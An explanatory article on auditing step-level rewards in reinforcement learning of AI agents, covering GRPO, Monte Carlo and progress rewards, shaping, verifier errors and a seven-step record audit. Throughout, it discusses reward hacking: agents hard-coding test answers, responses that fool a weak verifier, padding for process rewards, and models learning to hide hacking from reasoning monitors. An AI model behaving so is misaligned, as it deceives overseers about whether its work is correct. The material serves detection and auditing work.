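# Auditing step-level rewards for AI agents: verifier feedback, leaked answers and other backing

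## How agents are rewarded step by step, and what can stand behind a reward

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by acting in an environment, such as a code repository or a web browser, and reading the results. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task several times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an update makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. In the simplest arrangement, each attempt gets one score, for its final result. Developers increasingly score individual steps as well. A step's score may be based on a test result, but it may also be based on a confident sentence in the agent's reasoning, tidy formatting, a hidden solution, or just the final score copied to earlier steps. The training algorithm uses the score in the same way whatever it is based on.

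A trajectory is the full record of one attempt. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes a coding agent's trajectory as alternating actions (a shell command, a file edit, a test run, a final response) and observations (the command's output, the test results, the contents of a file). An action and the observation it produced make up a step, which many papers call a turn.

Take a small repair job. A Python library misreads some dates, and an agent has to fix its date parser. One successful trajectory has six steps:

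1. The agent runs the repository's tests. Three fail, all of them in the date parser.
2. It searches the repository and finds the parser's file.
3. It opens the file and reads the function that splits a date into day, month and year.
4. With one command it rewrites that function and reruns the tests. One still fails.
5. It adds handling for two-digit years.
6. It reruns the tests, gets no failures and submits the repair.

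A verifier then checks the result. A verifier is any program, oracle or judge that checks an action, an intermediate result or a final answer. Here it is a set of tests that the agent never had, run on the repaired library. If all the tests pass, the trajectory gets an outcome reward of 1, and otherwise 0. A process reward is a score for one step, such as +1 for step 4. A process reward model (PRM) is a trained or prompted model that produces such scores.

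Process rewards are meant to help with credit assignment, the problem of deciding how much each step contributed to the result. A reader can do this by eye for six steps, but agent tasks typically take 10 to more than 100 turns, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the problem (Zhang, 2026). One software set-up it cites averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such an attempt fails because of a wrong tool call at turn 3, an outcome reward penalises the dozens of correct actions that follow as heavily as the mistake.

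Real trajectories mix right and wrong steps. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), experts labeled 8,509 steps in 1,000 trajectories of tool-using agents as +1 (correct and advancing the task), 0 (neutral or exploratory) or −1 (wrong or harmful). On GAIA, a set of web research questions, 12.4% of the steps in successful attempts were wrong, and 27.1% of the steps in failed attempts were right. On the function-calling tasks of BFCL, 64.3% of the steps in failed attempts were right. These figures partly reflect a labeling convention, since the annotators also marked down every later step that depended on an uncorrected mistake. Still, a single score per attempt clearly rewards many wrong steps and punishes many right ones.

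Steps are easier to judge in mathematics, where checking a derivation's final answer usually means checking each line. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent can fail because it missed an action or had too little evidence, even when no step is visibly invalid. For example, an agent that submitted the date parser after step 4 would fail because it did nothing further, even though the edit at step 4 was fine.

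### From scores to updates

Much of the work on agents uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. It compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt gets an advantage, which measures how much better it scored than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

In this formula $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean score and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. The sign of the advantage sets the direction of the update and its magnitude sets the strength. Suppose four attempts at the date parser score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is 0.5, so the successful attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.5 = 1.5 and each failed one gets −0.5. (Some papers use the population standard deviation, which is 0.433 here and gives the successful attempt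 1.73.)

Every token in the successful attempt gets the same advantage of 1.5, whether it belongs to the decisive edit or to a pointless search. When all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that a group of $n$ attempts contains both successes and failures as $1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the success rate of a single attempt. For a hard task with $p = 0.05$, this is 34% with eight attempts and 81% with thirty-two.

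Process rewards enter as a second term. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, who train a video-editing agent, write the advantage of attempt $i$ at step $t$ as

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda\,\frac{r_{i,t} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t + \epsilon}$$

Here $A_i^{\text{out}}$ is the outcome advantage from before, $r_{i,t}$ is the process reward, $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and sample standard deviation of the group's process rewards at that step, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.5. Suppose the four attempts at the date parser earn process rewards of +1, 0, 0 and −1 at step 4, with the +1 going to the successful attempt. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 0.82, so the +1 is normalized to 1.22, and the weight halves that to 0.61. The successful attempt's advantage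 at step 4 rises from 1.5 to about 2.1. The advantage of the failed attempt with the −1 drops from −0.5 to about −1.1, and the other two don't change.

The process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* normalises step scores across the whole group, then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses process scores only when the verifier has rejected every attempt in the group. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does not normalise steps across attempts, partly because the fourth step may be an edit in one attempt and a file search in another. It adds the step's credit directly to the outcome advantage.

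None of these formulas has a term for the source of $r_{i,t}$, so a +1 adds 0.61 whether it is based on a test log or a guess.

### A step reward with evidence behind it

The backing of a process reward is whatever the reward is based on. At step 4 of the date parser, the backing can be the test log, which shows three failures at step 1 and one at step 4. This is legitimate backing, and if the stored reward includes a reference (a pointer to the log), anyone with the trajectory can open the log and check.

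*SWE-MILE* puts the idea into practice. A second, isolated copy of the repository replays each action that changes the code and runs the task's tests after it. Cui and colleagues then compute

$$\Phi = p - 0.1\cdot\mathbf{1}[b>0] - 0.5\,b$$

where $p$ is the share of the originally failing tests that now pass, $b$ is the share of originally passing tests that now fail, and the middle term subtracts 0.1 as soon as anything breaks. The step earns 0.2 times the change in $\Phi$. In the date parser, if the three failures are the tests to repair, step 4 fixes two of them, so $\Phi$ goes from 0 to 0.67 and the step earns 0.13. Had the same edit broken one of a hundred previously passing tests, it would have earned 0.11. An agent that breaks a test and then repairs it gains nothing on balance, since the loss and the recovery cancel.

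A reward with legitimate backing can still be wrong. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) stresses that passing a local check establishes only the property that the check's rule tests. An edit that hard-codes the answers for two test dates would also reduce the failures from three to one. That would be reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. An auditor can still use the test log to see what the reward was given for and compare that with the edit.

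### Four other things a step reward can rest on

Now keep the +1 at step 4 and change its origin.

Suppose the agent rewrites the function but does not run the tests, and states in its private reasoning that it has fixed the confusion of day and month. A scorer that gives +1 for this statement is relying only on the agent's claim. Several judges do not give credit for such unsupported claims. Zhao and colleagues remove the reasoning fields from what their process judge receives. *EVIDENT* (2026), which evaluates agents that operate graphical interfaces, accepts an agent's thoughts as evidence only where the screen shows the same information. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) argues that a verifier cannot rely on the agent's own account because models trained against monitors of their reasoning can learn to hide the signs of reward hacking.

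Other researchers include the agent's reasoning in what is scored. The reward model for data-analysis agents in *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) gives a single score to each unit of reasoning, action and observation. This can be harmless if the scorer uses the reasoning to identify what an edit was for and still requires the observation to confirm it. But an auditor cannot tell from the single score whether the scorer required that confirmation.

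The scorer might instead give +1 because the tool call at step 4 was well formed, even if the edit inside it made the parser worse. *ARCHER* (2026), which trains small language models, includes a "process-discipline" component of this type in a larger reward. The component gives 0.4 for structural format, 0.2 for containing a verification action, 0.2 for staying under a length limit and 0.2 for giving a final answer, and subtracts 0.5 for answering prematurely. A trajectory with a wrong answer can score the full 1.0, because the component doesn't check whether the answer is right or what the verification action found.

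Researchers disagree about format rewards. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) leaves them out because they can hinder exploration, and Zhao and colleagues give no reward for valid JSON alone. Cui and colleagues criticise rewards for valid tool calls as a measure of protocol compliance, yet they subtract 0.25 for each malformed output, which is more than the 0.2 an agent can earn directly by repairing every failing test. Some such penalty is defensible, since an agent whose commands do not parse cannot repair anything, but this does not show that a well-formed step made progress.

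Matching a hidden solution is a subtler case. Software datasets often include a reference patch, the fix that the library's maintainers made. Suppose the scorer has this patch but the agent does not, and step 4 earns +1 because its edit resembles the patch. Material shown to a scorer or teacher but not to the agent is called privileged information. An equally good repair with a different structure would earn less. The reward also causes answer leakage, because each update passes a little of the maintainers' choices to the agent, which should have had to find a repair itself.

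Many researchers reward similarity to a reference solution and don't regard this as a fault. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) lists it as one of the standard families of reward, measured by anything from overlapping text to matching syntax trees. *VideoVera* (2026) rewards a video model when its chain of claims agrees with a reference chain, and keeps that credit even if the final answer is wrong. Whether such a reward is a problem depends largely on how many right answers there are. Some of the claims in *VideoVera* concern the movements and turns in a first-person video, and a sequence of turns has more or less one correct description, so matching the reference comes close to checking a fact. A date parser can be repaired correctly in many ways, so a correct repair may not resemble the reference.

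*SWE-MILE* falls in between. It rewards the agent for finding the relevant files as well as for the test results, and the list of relevant files can come from the reference patch. If that patch changes only the parser's file, step 2 earns 0.01 when the file's path appears in the search results, and step 3 earns another 0.04 when the agent opens the file. A failed attempt to open it earns nothing, so the reward requires a real observation, although the hidden patch determines which observation counts.

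The last substitute is the final pass itself. The hidden tests succeed after step 6, and the training code writes +1 beside all six steps. The record now shows six process rewards and contains exactly as much information as one outcome reward. Outcome-only GRPO spreads its advantage over all steps in the same way, and there is nothing improper in that, because nobody presents the result as a judgement on step 4. The fault lies in passing the copies off as evidence about steps. (How much a final result can reveal about a step in principle is a question for theory.)

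Pu and colleagues go further and defend training without step rewards. They argue that step-level signals are imperfect proxies for success that pull the agent towards the proxy, and that a better remedy for sparse rewards is to run more attempts until some succeed. A 14-billion-parameter model they trained this way topped the leaderboard of AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, in February 2026. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) argues instead that outcome rewards leave most turns of a long task unsupervised, and has a judge score each turn on what the environment returned next. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) advises against training a process objective on an outcome-only signal, because such a signal does not take reasons into account. This advice does not conflict with Pu and colleagues' method, since they do not claim to train a process objective.

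A model can also use the final result to score individual steps. In *Orchard* (2026), a teacher model reads a failed coding attempt together with its test outcome and estimates how likely success was at each step. Training then keeps the stretches where the estimate rises. The estimates rise and then fall in 98.9% of cases, which the paper takes as a sign of good calibration. This is weak evidence, because a teacher given the failed outcome may lower its estimates towards the end whether or not it found the mistake.

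### Where an answer key may sit

The hidden tests that grade the date parser are also an answer key, and there is nothing wrong with a verifier having one. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), the agent's copy of the repository contains neither the grading tests nor the reference solution. The verifier applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the project and discards any edits to test files, so the agent cannot read or alter the key. Zhao and colleagues' answer key is the film trailer that human editors released. Their outcome grader uses it, while their process judge works from the public task, the agent's actions and the observations.

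So an auditor learns little from finding an answer key somewhere in a training system, and has to ask what the step was rewarded for and what information the agent gets from the reward. A score for similarity to the reference patch does badly on both counts, because the step is rewarded for resembling one particular solution and the agent can learn from the score what that solution looks like. When *SWE-MILE* runs the task's tests on the code after step 4, it also uses hidden material, but any correct repair would earn the same credit, and the agent learns from the credit that its repair works, not how the maintainers wrote theirs.

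The environments in *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (2026) are a borderline case. They keep a hidden record of which analysis steps are due. A turn earns progress only if it produces new, inspectable evidence for exactly one of those steps; repeating a finished analysis or jumping ahead earns nothing. An agent trained on these rewards will presumably learn some of the hidden order. But each reward is based on evidence the agent produced from the data, which an auditor can inspect without seeing the hidden record.

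## What the final answer can and cannot say about a step: the theory

Copying a final score onto six steps adds no information. When several attempts share a starting point and then diverge, comparing their final results gives an estimate of what the steps were worth. Researchers have found several ways to make such estimates and have proved when they are good enough for training an agent. But an estimate that is good enough for training can still be inaccurate for a particular step.

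### Counting successes from a step

The most direct method is Monte Carlo estimation. A developer stops an attempt after some step and has a model continue from there $K$ times. The fraction of continuations that reach a correct final result estimates the value of the position, meaning the chance of success from there. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) labeled the steps of mathematical solutions this way, with eight continuations per step. Its soft label is the fraction itself, while its hard label counts a step as correct if at least one of the eight continuations gets the right answer.

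A high value may only mean that the position was already good before the step. The step's own contribution is the value after it minus the value before it. In the date parser example, suppose that 6 of 8 continuations repair the parser when they start after step 2, where the agent has found the file, and 6 of 8 also succeed when they start after step 3, where it has also read the function. The value is 0.75 both times, so step 3 gets no credit for progress. The agent did need to read the function, but the continuations that start after step 2 read it anyway.

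Now suppose step 4 is a bad edit that swaps day and month. In the continuations, the agent reruns the tests, sees new failures and rewrites the function, and 6 of 8 continuations still end in a correct repair. The bad edit gets a soft label of 0.75, a hard label of "correct" and a progress credit of 0, the same values as the necessary step 3. The estimate is working as intended, because it measures the chance of eventual success, and an agent that can see its errors recovers from many of them.

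Eight continuations is also a very small sample. If the true chance of success is 0.75, the measured fraction has a standard error of about 0.15, and the difference between two such fractions has a standard error of about 0.22. A drop from 6 successes to 5 therefore means little. For an agent, each continuation also has to start from a restored repository or web page, which is the practical problem in replaying agent steps.

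### Progress rewards

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, use the change in value as a process reward, but they measure it with a different model, which they call the prover. Write $Q^\mu(s_t, a_t)$ for the prover $\mu$'s chance of success after the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The reward for the step is

$$A^\mu(s_t,a_t) = Q^\mu(s_t,a_t) - Q^\mu(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

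and training adds a multiple of it to the outcome reward.

The agent's own success rate is unsuitable for measuring progress, because the resulting step rewards only repeat the outcome update at greater strength. Outcome training already weights each action by the agent's chance of success after it. Subtracting the chance before the action doesn't change the expected update, because that chance is the same whichever action the agent picks.

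A very strong prover is no better, since it succeeds from almost any point. Setlur and colleagues suggest starting with a "best-of-$K$" prover, which is the agent itself allowed $K$ tries. If a single try succeeds with probability $p$, this prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Suppose a step raises the agent's own chance from 10% to 20%. With $K=4$, the prover's chance rises from 34% to 59%, so the step's reward is 0.25. With $K=32$, it rises from 96.6% to 99.9%, and the reward is only 0.03.

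Their theorem shows that, for an idealized learner with exact values, the guaranteed improvement from one update grows with the variance of the prover's progress values across the agent's possible actions, and falls when the prover and the agent rank those actions in opposite ways. In experiments on mathematics with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, Setlur and colleagues got over 7% higher accuracy than with outcome rewards alone, and about six times the sample efficiency. The weaker 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both. Because a progress reward depends on the prover as much as on the step, an auditor who finds a progress reward of zero needs to know which model continued from that step.

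Rewarding the value of a position is riskier than rewarding the change in value. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that progress, the change in value, can serve as the step reward without changing which policy (rule for choosing actions) is best, whichever policy is used to measure it. They also construct a task in which rewarding the values leads to a policy that scores at least 1/3 lower than the best one on a scale from 0 to 1. Roughly, an agent that earns 0.75 for every step in a promising position has a reason to stay there.

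### Implicit step rewards

Continuations are expensive, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, do without them. Their method is OPRL (iStar in the later literature). It ranks complete attempts by outcome and trains a second language model to prefer the better attempt in each pair. The reward for a step is then a log-ratio between two models:

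$$r_t = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the second model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the latest snapshot of the agent, $h_t$ is everything that came before the action, and $\beta$ is a scale factor. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the second model assigns the edit at step 4 a probability 1.5 times the snapshot's, the edit gets a reward of 0.1 × ln 1.5 ≈ 0.04. An action gets about −0.07 if the second model assigns it half the snapshot's probability.

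These rewards add up to the log-ratio for the whole attempt, and the training loss compares only such totals. No individual step has a label, so how the total divides among the steps depends on what the second model has generalized from other attempts.

Liu and colleagues prove that the total equals the attempt's hidden utility plus a constant for each task. The proof assumes that preferences between attempts follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds depend only on the difference in utility. It also assumes that the second model has reached the global optimum of its loss, and that the loss uses the agent's snapshot as its reference model. A second model trained one step at a time on a limited number of pairs will not be at that optimum.

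The method still raised goal completion on SOTOPIA, a benchmark of role-played social situations, by up to 14% when the agent talked to a copy of itself and 48% when it talked to GPT-4o. These gains suggest that the training signal is useful, but they don't show that a step with a positive number is correct.

### The case that outcomes are enough

If outcomes can support all these estimates, developers may not need step labels at all. Jia and colleagues prove a version of this for offline learning, where the data are a fixed set of past attempts, each with a total reward. Their method starts with a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate step-reward functions and picks the one whose rewards best add up to the observed totals. Any algorithm that expects step rewards can then use the result. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in a policy's predicted average return is at most of order

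$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an attempt and $n$ the number of attempts. The coverage $C$ is the largest factor by which the policy takes some action in some state more often than the policy that produced the data. Apart from powers of $H$, learning from step labels needs as much data.

If many attempts pass through the same state after step 4, with different histories and different continuations, an error before that state, such as too much reward for step 3, will not reliably be offset by an opposite error after it, such as too little for step 5. The totals then fit badly, which reveals that there are errors.

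This argument assumes Markov states, meaning that what happens next depends on the current state and not on how the agent got there. The theorem also requires the true step reward to be among the candidates and the data to cover whatever the new policy will do. Coverage is hard to achieve with language models because their state is usually the whole context. Two attempts that differ in one early word therefore never share a state again, and $C$ becomes a ratio between whole attempts. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 60 actions, it is $2^{60}$ (about $10^{18}$) times as likely to produce the whole sequence. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their advantage disappears in this token-level setting.

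An agent that gathers its own data can also need far more attempts to learn from outcomes than from step rewards. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that explores efficiently from outcomes alone under similar conditions. But they also construct a two-step task whose reward depends on $d$ unknown parameters, where learning from outcomes takes a number of attempts exponential in $d$. With step rewards, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts are enough to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy.

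Even where the offline theorem holds, it concerns average returns. Suppose every attempt contains a search and an edit. Moving 0.2 of credit from the edit to the search leaves every total unchanged, so outcome data cannot show which split is right. This is harmless when the goal is a good policy, but an auditor wants to know how much credit the edit deserves.

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) argues that ordinary outcome training already contains step rewards. In the date parser example, the four attempts scored 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gave advantages of 1.5 for the success and −0.5 for each failure. If the successful attempt and one failed attempt are identical, token for token, through step 3, the success pushes the shared tokens up by 1.5 and the failure pushes them down by 0.5. The net push is 1.0, or 0.5 per copy. A Monte Carlo process reward gives the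 same number. The two attempts that share this opening have a mean score of 0.5, and subtracting the mean of all four scores (0.25) and dividing by their standard deviation (0.5) gives 0.5.

The equivalence is exact if every token in the group has equal weight in the loss and training makes one update per batch. It matters only if attempts share openings, because where attempts do not overlap, the hidden process reward is the attempt's own final score. In two training runs on mathematics with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, Sullivan and Koller found overlap in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six attempts and in all 1,100 groups of thirty-six, though these figures count even a short shared opening. However, Liu and colleagues point out that agents in open-ended text environments rarely reach identical states.

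GRPO can also discourage the opening of a group's best attempt when other attempts share that opening and fail. In one of Sullivan and Koller's examples, six attempts score 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0 and 0, and the last three begin identically. Those three average 0.33, below the group's mean of 0.42, so GRPO makes their shared opening less likely. Dividing each token's weight by the number of attempts that share it reduces this effect, and this variant beat ordinary GRPO in 15 of 20 benchmark comparisons.

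### Where outcome labels fall short

Outcome-based labels work less well for finding wrong steps. Zhang and colleagues labeled the steps of 860,000 mathematical solutions twice, once by Monte Carlo estimation and once with a 72-billion-parameter language model that judged each step. They trained a reward model on each set of labels, and a third on about 264,000 human-labeled samples. They then used ProcessBench to test whether the models could find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there was none. The ProcessBench F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions.

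| Source of labels | ProcessBench, average F1 | GSM8K (easy) | Omni-MATH (hard) | Accuracy when choosing the best of 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| Judge | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| Humans | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

Monte Carlo labels did best on easy problems and generalized worst to hard ones. The order reversed when the models chose among finished answers, although the differences were small and a simple majority vote (66.2%) beat all three. Monte Carlo and human labels differed most on solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. A model trained on a public Monte Carlo dataset located the error in 3.8% of these cases on average, against 38.2% for the same base model trained on human labels.

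These comparisons are not perfectly controlled, because the human labels cover different solutions and Monte Carlo labels depend on the model that writes the continuations. But the judge and the Monte Carlo method labeled the same solutions, so the gap between them comes from the labels. Comparing an outcome-only verifier with an exact oracle is a more direct test, in tasks simple enough to have such an oracle.

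None of this contradicts Jia and colleagues' theorem, which is about finding a good policy, not locating mistakes. The two kinds of label can also be combined. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the judge's labels and the continuation-based labels put the error in the same place. This left about 40% of the data, and a model trained on it did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

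### Shaping: step rewards that cancel

If step rewards are unreliable, a developer may want to use them for guidance without letting them change the goal. Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, does this. The developer assigns each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, for instance an estimated chance of success, and pays the agent for changes in it:

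$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually 1 for language models. Adding up the extra terms over an attempt of $T$ steps then gives

$$\big[\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big] + \big[\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots + \big[\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_T)\big] = \Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Set the potential of every finished attempt to 0, and the sum is $-\Phi(s_1)$. All attempts at a task start from the same state, so they all lose the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

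Suppose the date parser starts at a potential of 0.4 and reaches 0.9 after a good edit at step 4. The agent gains 0.5 before submission and loses 0.9 on submission, for a total of −0.4. An agent that makes no progress stays at 0.4 and loses that on submission, so its total is also −0.4.

The condition on finished attempts is easy to miss. The reward in *SWE-MILE* is also a change in a potential, but an attempt keeps its final potential, so one that repairs two of three tests ends with 0.13 more reward than one that repairs none. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithm of the estimated chance that the reasoning is still correct as its potential. A step with a 10% risk of going wrong gets a reward of ln 0.9, or −0.11, and one with a 50% risk gets −0.69. These rewards add up to the log of the reward model's estimated chance of a correct answer.

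The guarantee also applies only to methods that optimize the sum of the rewards. OPRL and *SWE-MILE* add each step's term only to that step's advantage, without the later terms that would cancel it. Liu and colleagues describe their implicit rewards as potential-based shaping, but the guarantee does not automatically extend to this update.

*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adapts two more general shaping methods to process reward models and proves that both preserve the best policy. The simpler one, GRM, subtracts the attempt's mean process reward from each step's reward. For example, rewards of +1, +1, +1 and −1 have a mean of 0.5, so they become 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. These sum to zero, so an agent can't gain by padding its answer with plausible lines. The other, ADOPS, changes process rewards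 only where necessary. It lowers them in a wrong attempt whose total would otherwise rival that of the best correct attempt, and raises them in a correct attempt whose total would otherwise fall behind.

Their test used about 84,000 stored answers to 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Every line of reasoning in these answers has a label of +1 or −1. They checked which answers to each question had the highest total of process and outcome reward. With the original rewards, 3.2% of all answers were wrong but had the highest total, and another 44.8% were correct but did not have the highest total. With GRM or ADOPS, both figures fell to zero.

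This test involved no training, and the result for GRM follows from arithmetic, because once the process rewards add up to zero, every correct answer totals 1 and every wrong answer totals 0. The 44.8% also overstates the danger, since it includes short correct answers that score lower than a longer correct answer to the same question. The 3.2% is better evidence of an incentive to hack.

Shaping makes step rewards harder to audit. Under GRM, a line labeled +1 can end up with 0.5 in one attempt and 0 in another where every line earned +1, so an auditor cannot tell from the final number how the line was labeled. Shaping's guarantee is also not evidence that the step rewards are accurate, because a random potential cancels just as well as an accurate one.

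### When the verifier itself is wrong

Shaping preserves the best policy under the outcome reward, even if that reward is faulty. For example, a repair might pass the hidden tests but misread dates before 1970, which no test covers. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) define a hack as a response that the verifier wrongly accepts, and ask what training data can reveal about hacks. They assume a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct response.

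Their main argument compares a world where every response the verifier accepts is correct with one where some accepted responses are hacks. Training starts in both worlds from the same model with the same random choices. The first response, the verifier's verdict and the resulting update are therefore the same in both, so the second response is too, and so on to the end of training. Because the two training records are identical, any monitor that uses only this record raises an alarm equally often in both worlds.

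Information that hacks exist does not help such a monitor much. For any accepted response, there is a possible world in which the monitor mislabels it at least half the time. No correction based on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct responses, because a correction that works in one world does damage in another where the hacks and the correct responses are swapped.

The proof covers everything computed from the record, including further queries to the same verifier. Monte Carlo values, progress rewards and implicit rewards therefore cannot expose a hack if they are based only on that verifier's verdicts. The proof does not apply to a monitor with knowledge of the task. For example, someone who reads the edit and knows what a date before 1970 should look like can rule out some of the possible worlds.

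Left alone, training can make the problem worse. In the simplest model, with one correct response, one hack and one rejected response, the hack gains on the correct response exactly when it is already the more likely of the two. An audit, which reveals whether an accepted response is really correct, supplies the missing information. Moya and colleagues use audits to add a correction $u$ to each update:

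$$u = -\lambda\left(I - \frac{g\,g^\top}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\right)\nabla p_A$$

Here $p_A$ is the probability that the model produces one of the hacks found by audit, $g$ is the gradient of the verifier's reward, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Pushing directly against $\nabla p_A$ would make those hacks rarer, but it could also suppress correct responses that depend on the same parameters. The bracket removes the component of this push along $g$, so the correction has no immediate effect on the overall acceptance rate. Since accepted responses are either correct or hacks, any probability the correction removes from hacks moves to correct responses.

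The guarantee has several conditions:

- The probabilities must change smoothly with the model's parameters, and correct responses and hacks must both remain possible.
- The audits must cover every hack that the model might produce during training.
- The correction must be strong enough to outweigh the verifier's push towards hacks. To bound the share of hacks over a whole training period, it must also keep a minimum strength throughout.

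A partial audit can be enough if the hacks it finds give a correction in roughly the right direction. The proof also assumes exact gradients and continuous updates, which real training only approximates.

Moya and colleagues tested the correction on a half-billion-parameter model that had to replace the digits in a sequence. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was correct only for those two. After 20 rounds of GRPO without the correction, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when audits covered every accepted response, and 95.2% when they covered a random quarter of them. The task was designed to invite this hack and the audits were always right, so these results show that the method can work, but not how well it would work on software repairs.

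### Recording an outcome estimate as an estimate

These uses of outcomes are all honest if the developer records what the number is. For step 4, the entry might read "6 of 8 continuations succeeded before the step and 6 of 8 after it", and name the model that produced the continuations and the tests used to judge the results, so that an auditor can rerun them. For an implicit reward, the entry needs the two probabilities and the snapshots that produced them. Copying the final pass into a field called "step correctness" would instead record a judgement that nobody made.

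Step scores copied from the final result can be hard to recognize. With a discount of 0.9 for each remaining step, a final score of 1 becomes 0.59, 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.90 and 1.00 over the six steps, which could be mistaken for rising estimates that the repair will succeed. An auditor can check by trying to predict the stored scores from the final result, the step's position and the length of the attempt. If the prediction is always exact, the scores hold no information about what the agent did at any step. If it isn't, the auditor still has to trace the scores to the continuations, probabilities or observations they came from.

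## Checking that each step reward cites something observed

The most direct way to trace a step score to its source is to read the stored record. A record audit requires only the trajectory, the scorer's output and the rule the scorer was meant to follow, so it can be done without retraining or new attempts at the task.

In the date parser example, the step-4 reward is +0.13, for the edit that cut the failing tests from three to one. Its entry cites the test logs from steps 1 and 4 and gives the rule from *SWE-MILE*, which sets the reward at 0.2 times the change in $\Phi$. The step-3 reward is +1, for reading the function. Its entry gives the same rule, includes the claim that the agent found the cause of the bug, and cites the test log from step 6, which shows no failures.

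### Seven checks, in order

1. Does the reward carry a reference? Both do. A score without one may still be accurate, but nobody can confirm it from the record, so an auditor should count it as unbacked. The step-4 reward needs two references because it pays for a change, and a single log can't show a change.
2. Does the cited record exist? The auditor looks up all three logs and finds them. If the entry also stores a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents), the auditor can tell whether anyone has altered a log since.
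3. Does it belong to this trajectory? All three do. Test logs from different attempts at the same task can look nearly identical, so the auditor compares attempt identifiers and code versions. Search agents sometimes cite passages they never retrieved, and a coding agent's log may come from a file it should not have seen.
4. Was it available by the end of the step? The step-4 log is that step's own observation, and the log from step 1 is still current because steps 2 and 3 only read files. The step-3 reward fails here, since its log appeared three steps later.
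5. Does it support the claim? For step 4, the auditor compares the names of the failing tests. If the edit had repaired all three and broken a different one, the count would also have dropped from three to one. The step-3 reward fails again, because passing tests at the end don't show what the agent understood when it read the function.
6. Does the score follow from the stated rule? Step 4 repaired two of three tests, and 0.2 × 0.67 is 0.13. Reading a file changes no test result, so the rule gives step 3 a 0, not a +1.
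7. May the scorer abstain? The logs settle step 4, so the scorer has no need to. For step 3, the right entry for the claim about understanding is no score at all. A scorer whose output format demands a number for every step will supply one, so the auditor checks whether the instructions allow abstention and how often the scorer used it.

The step-3 reward is the final pass copied back to an earlier step, with a citation attached. It passes the first three checks, which a program can run, but fails when someone looks at the dates and content.

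The timing check is the most open to dispute. At step 5 the agent adds handling for two-digit years, but it doesn't run the tests until step 6. Under a strict rule, step 5 has no evidence, even though that edit fixed the last failure. *SWE-MILE* avoids this problem by running the tests itself after every code change. A log produced this way reflects the code exactly as step 5 left it, so accepting it seems fair regardless of when the verifier produced it.

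*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) kept the judge model and scoring instructions fixed and varied only whether the judge could see what happened after the scored step. For every judge model tested, seeing what came later changed which step got the credit. Judges that saw the whole trajectory largely preferred late steps connected with the reference solution. The sample was small, at 23 episodes, but a shift toward those steps should worry an auditor.

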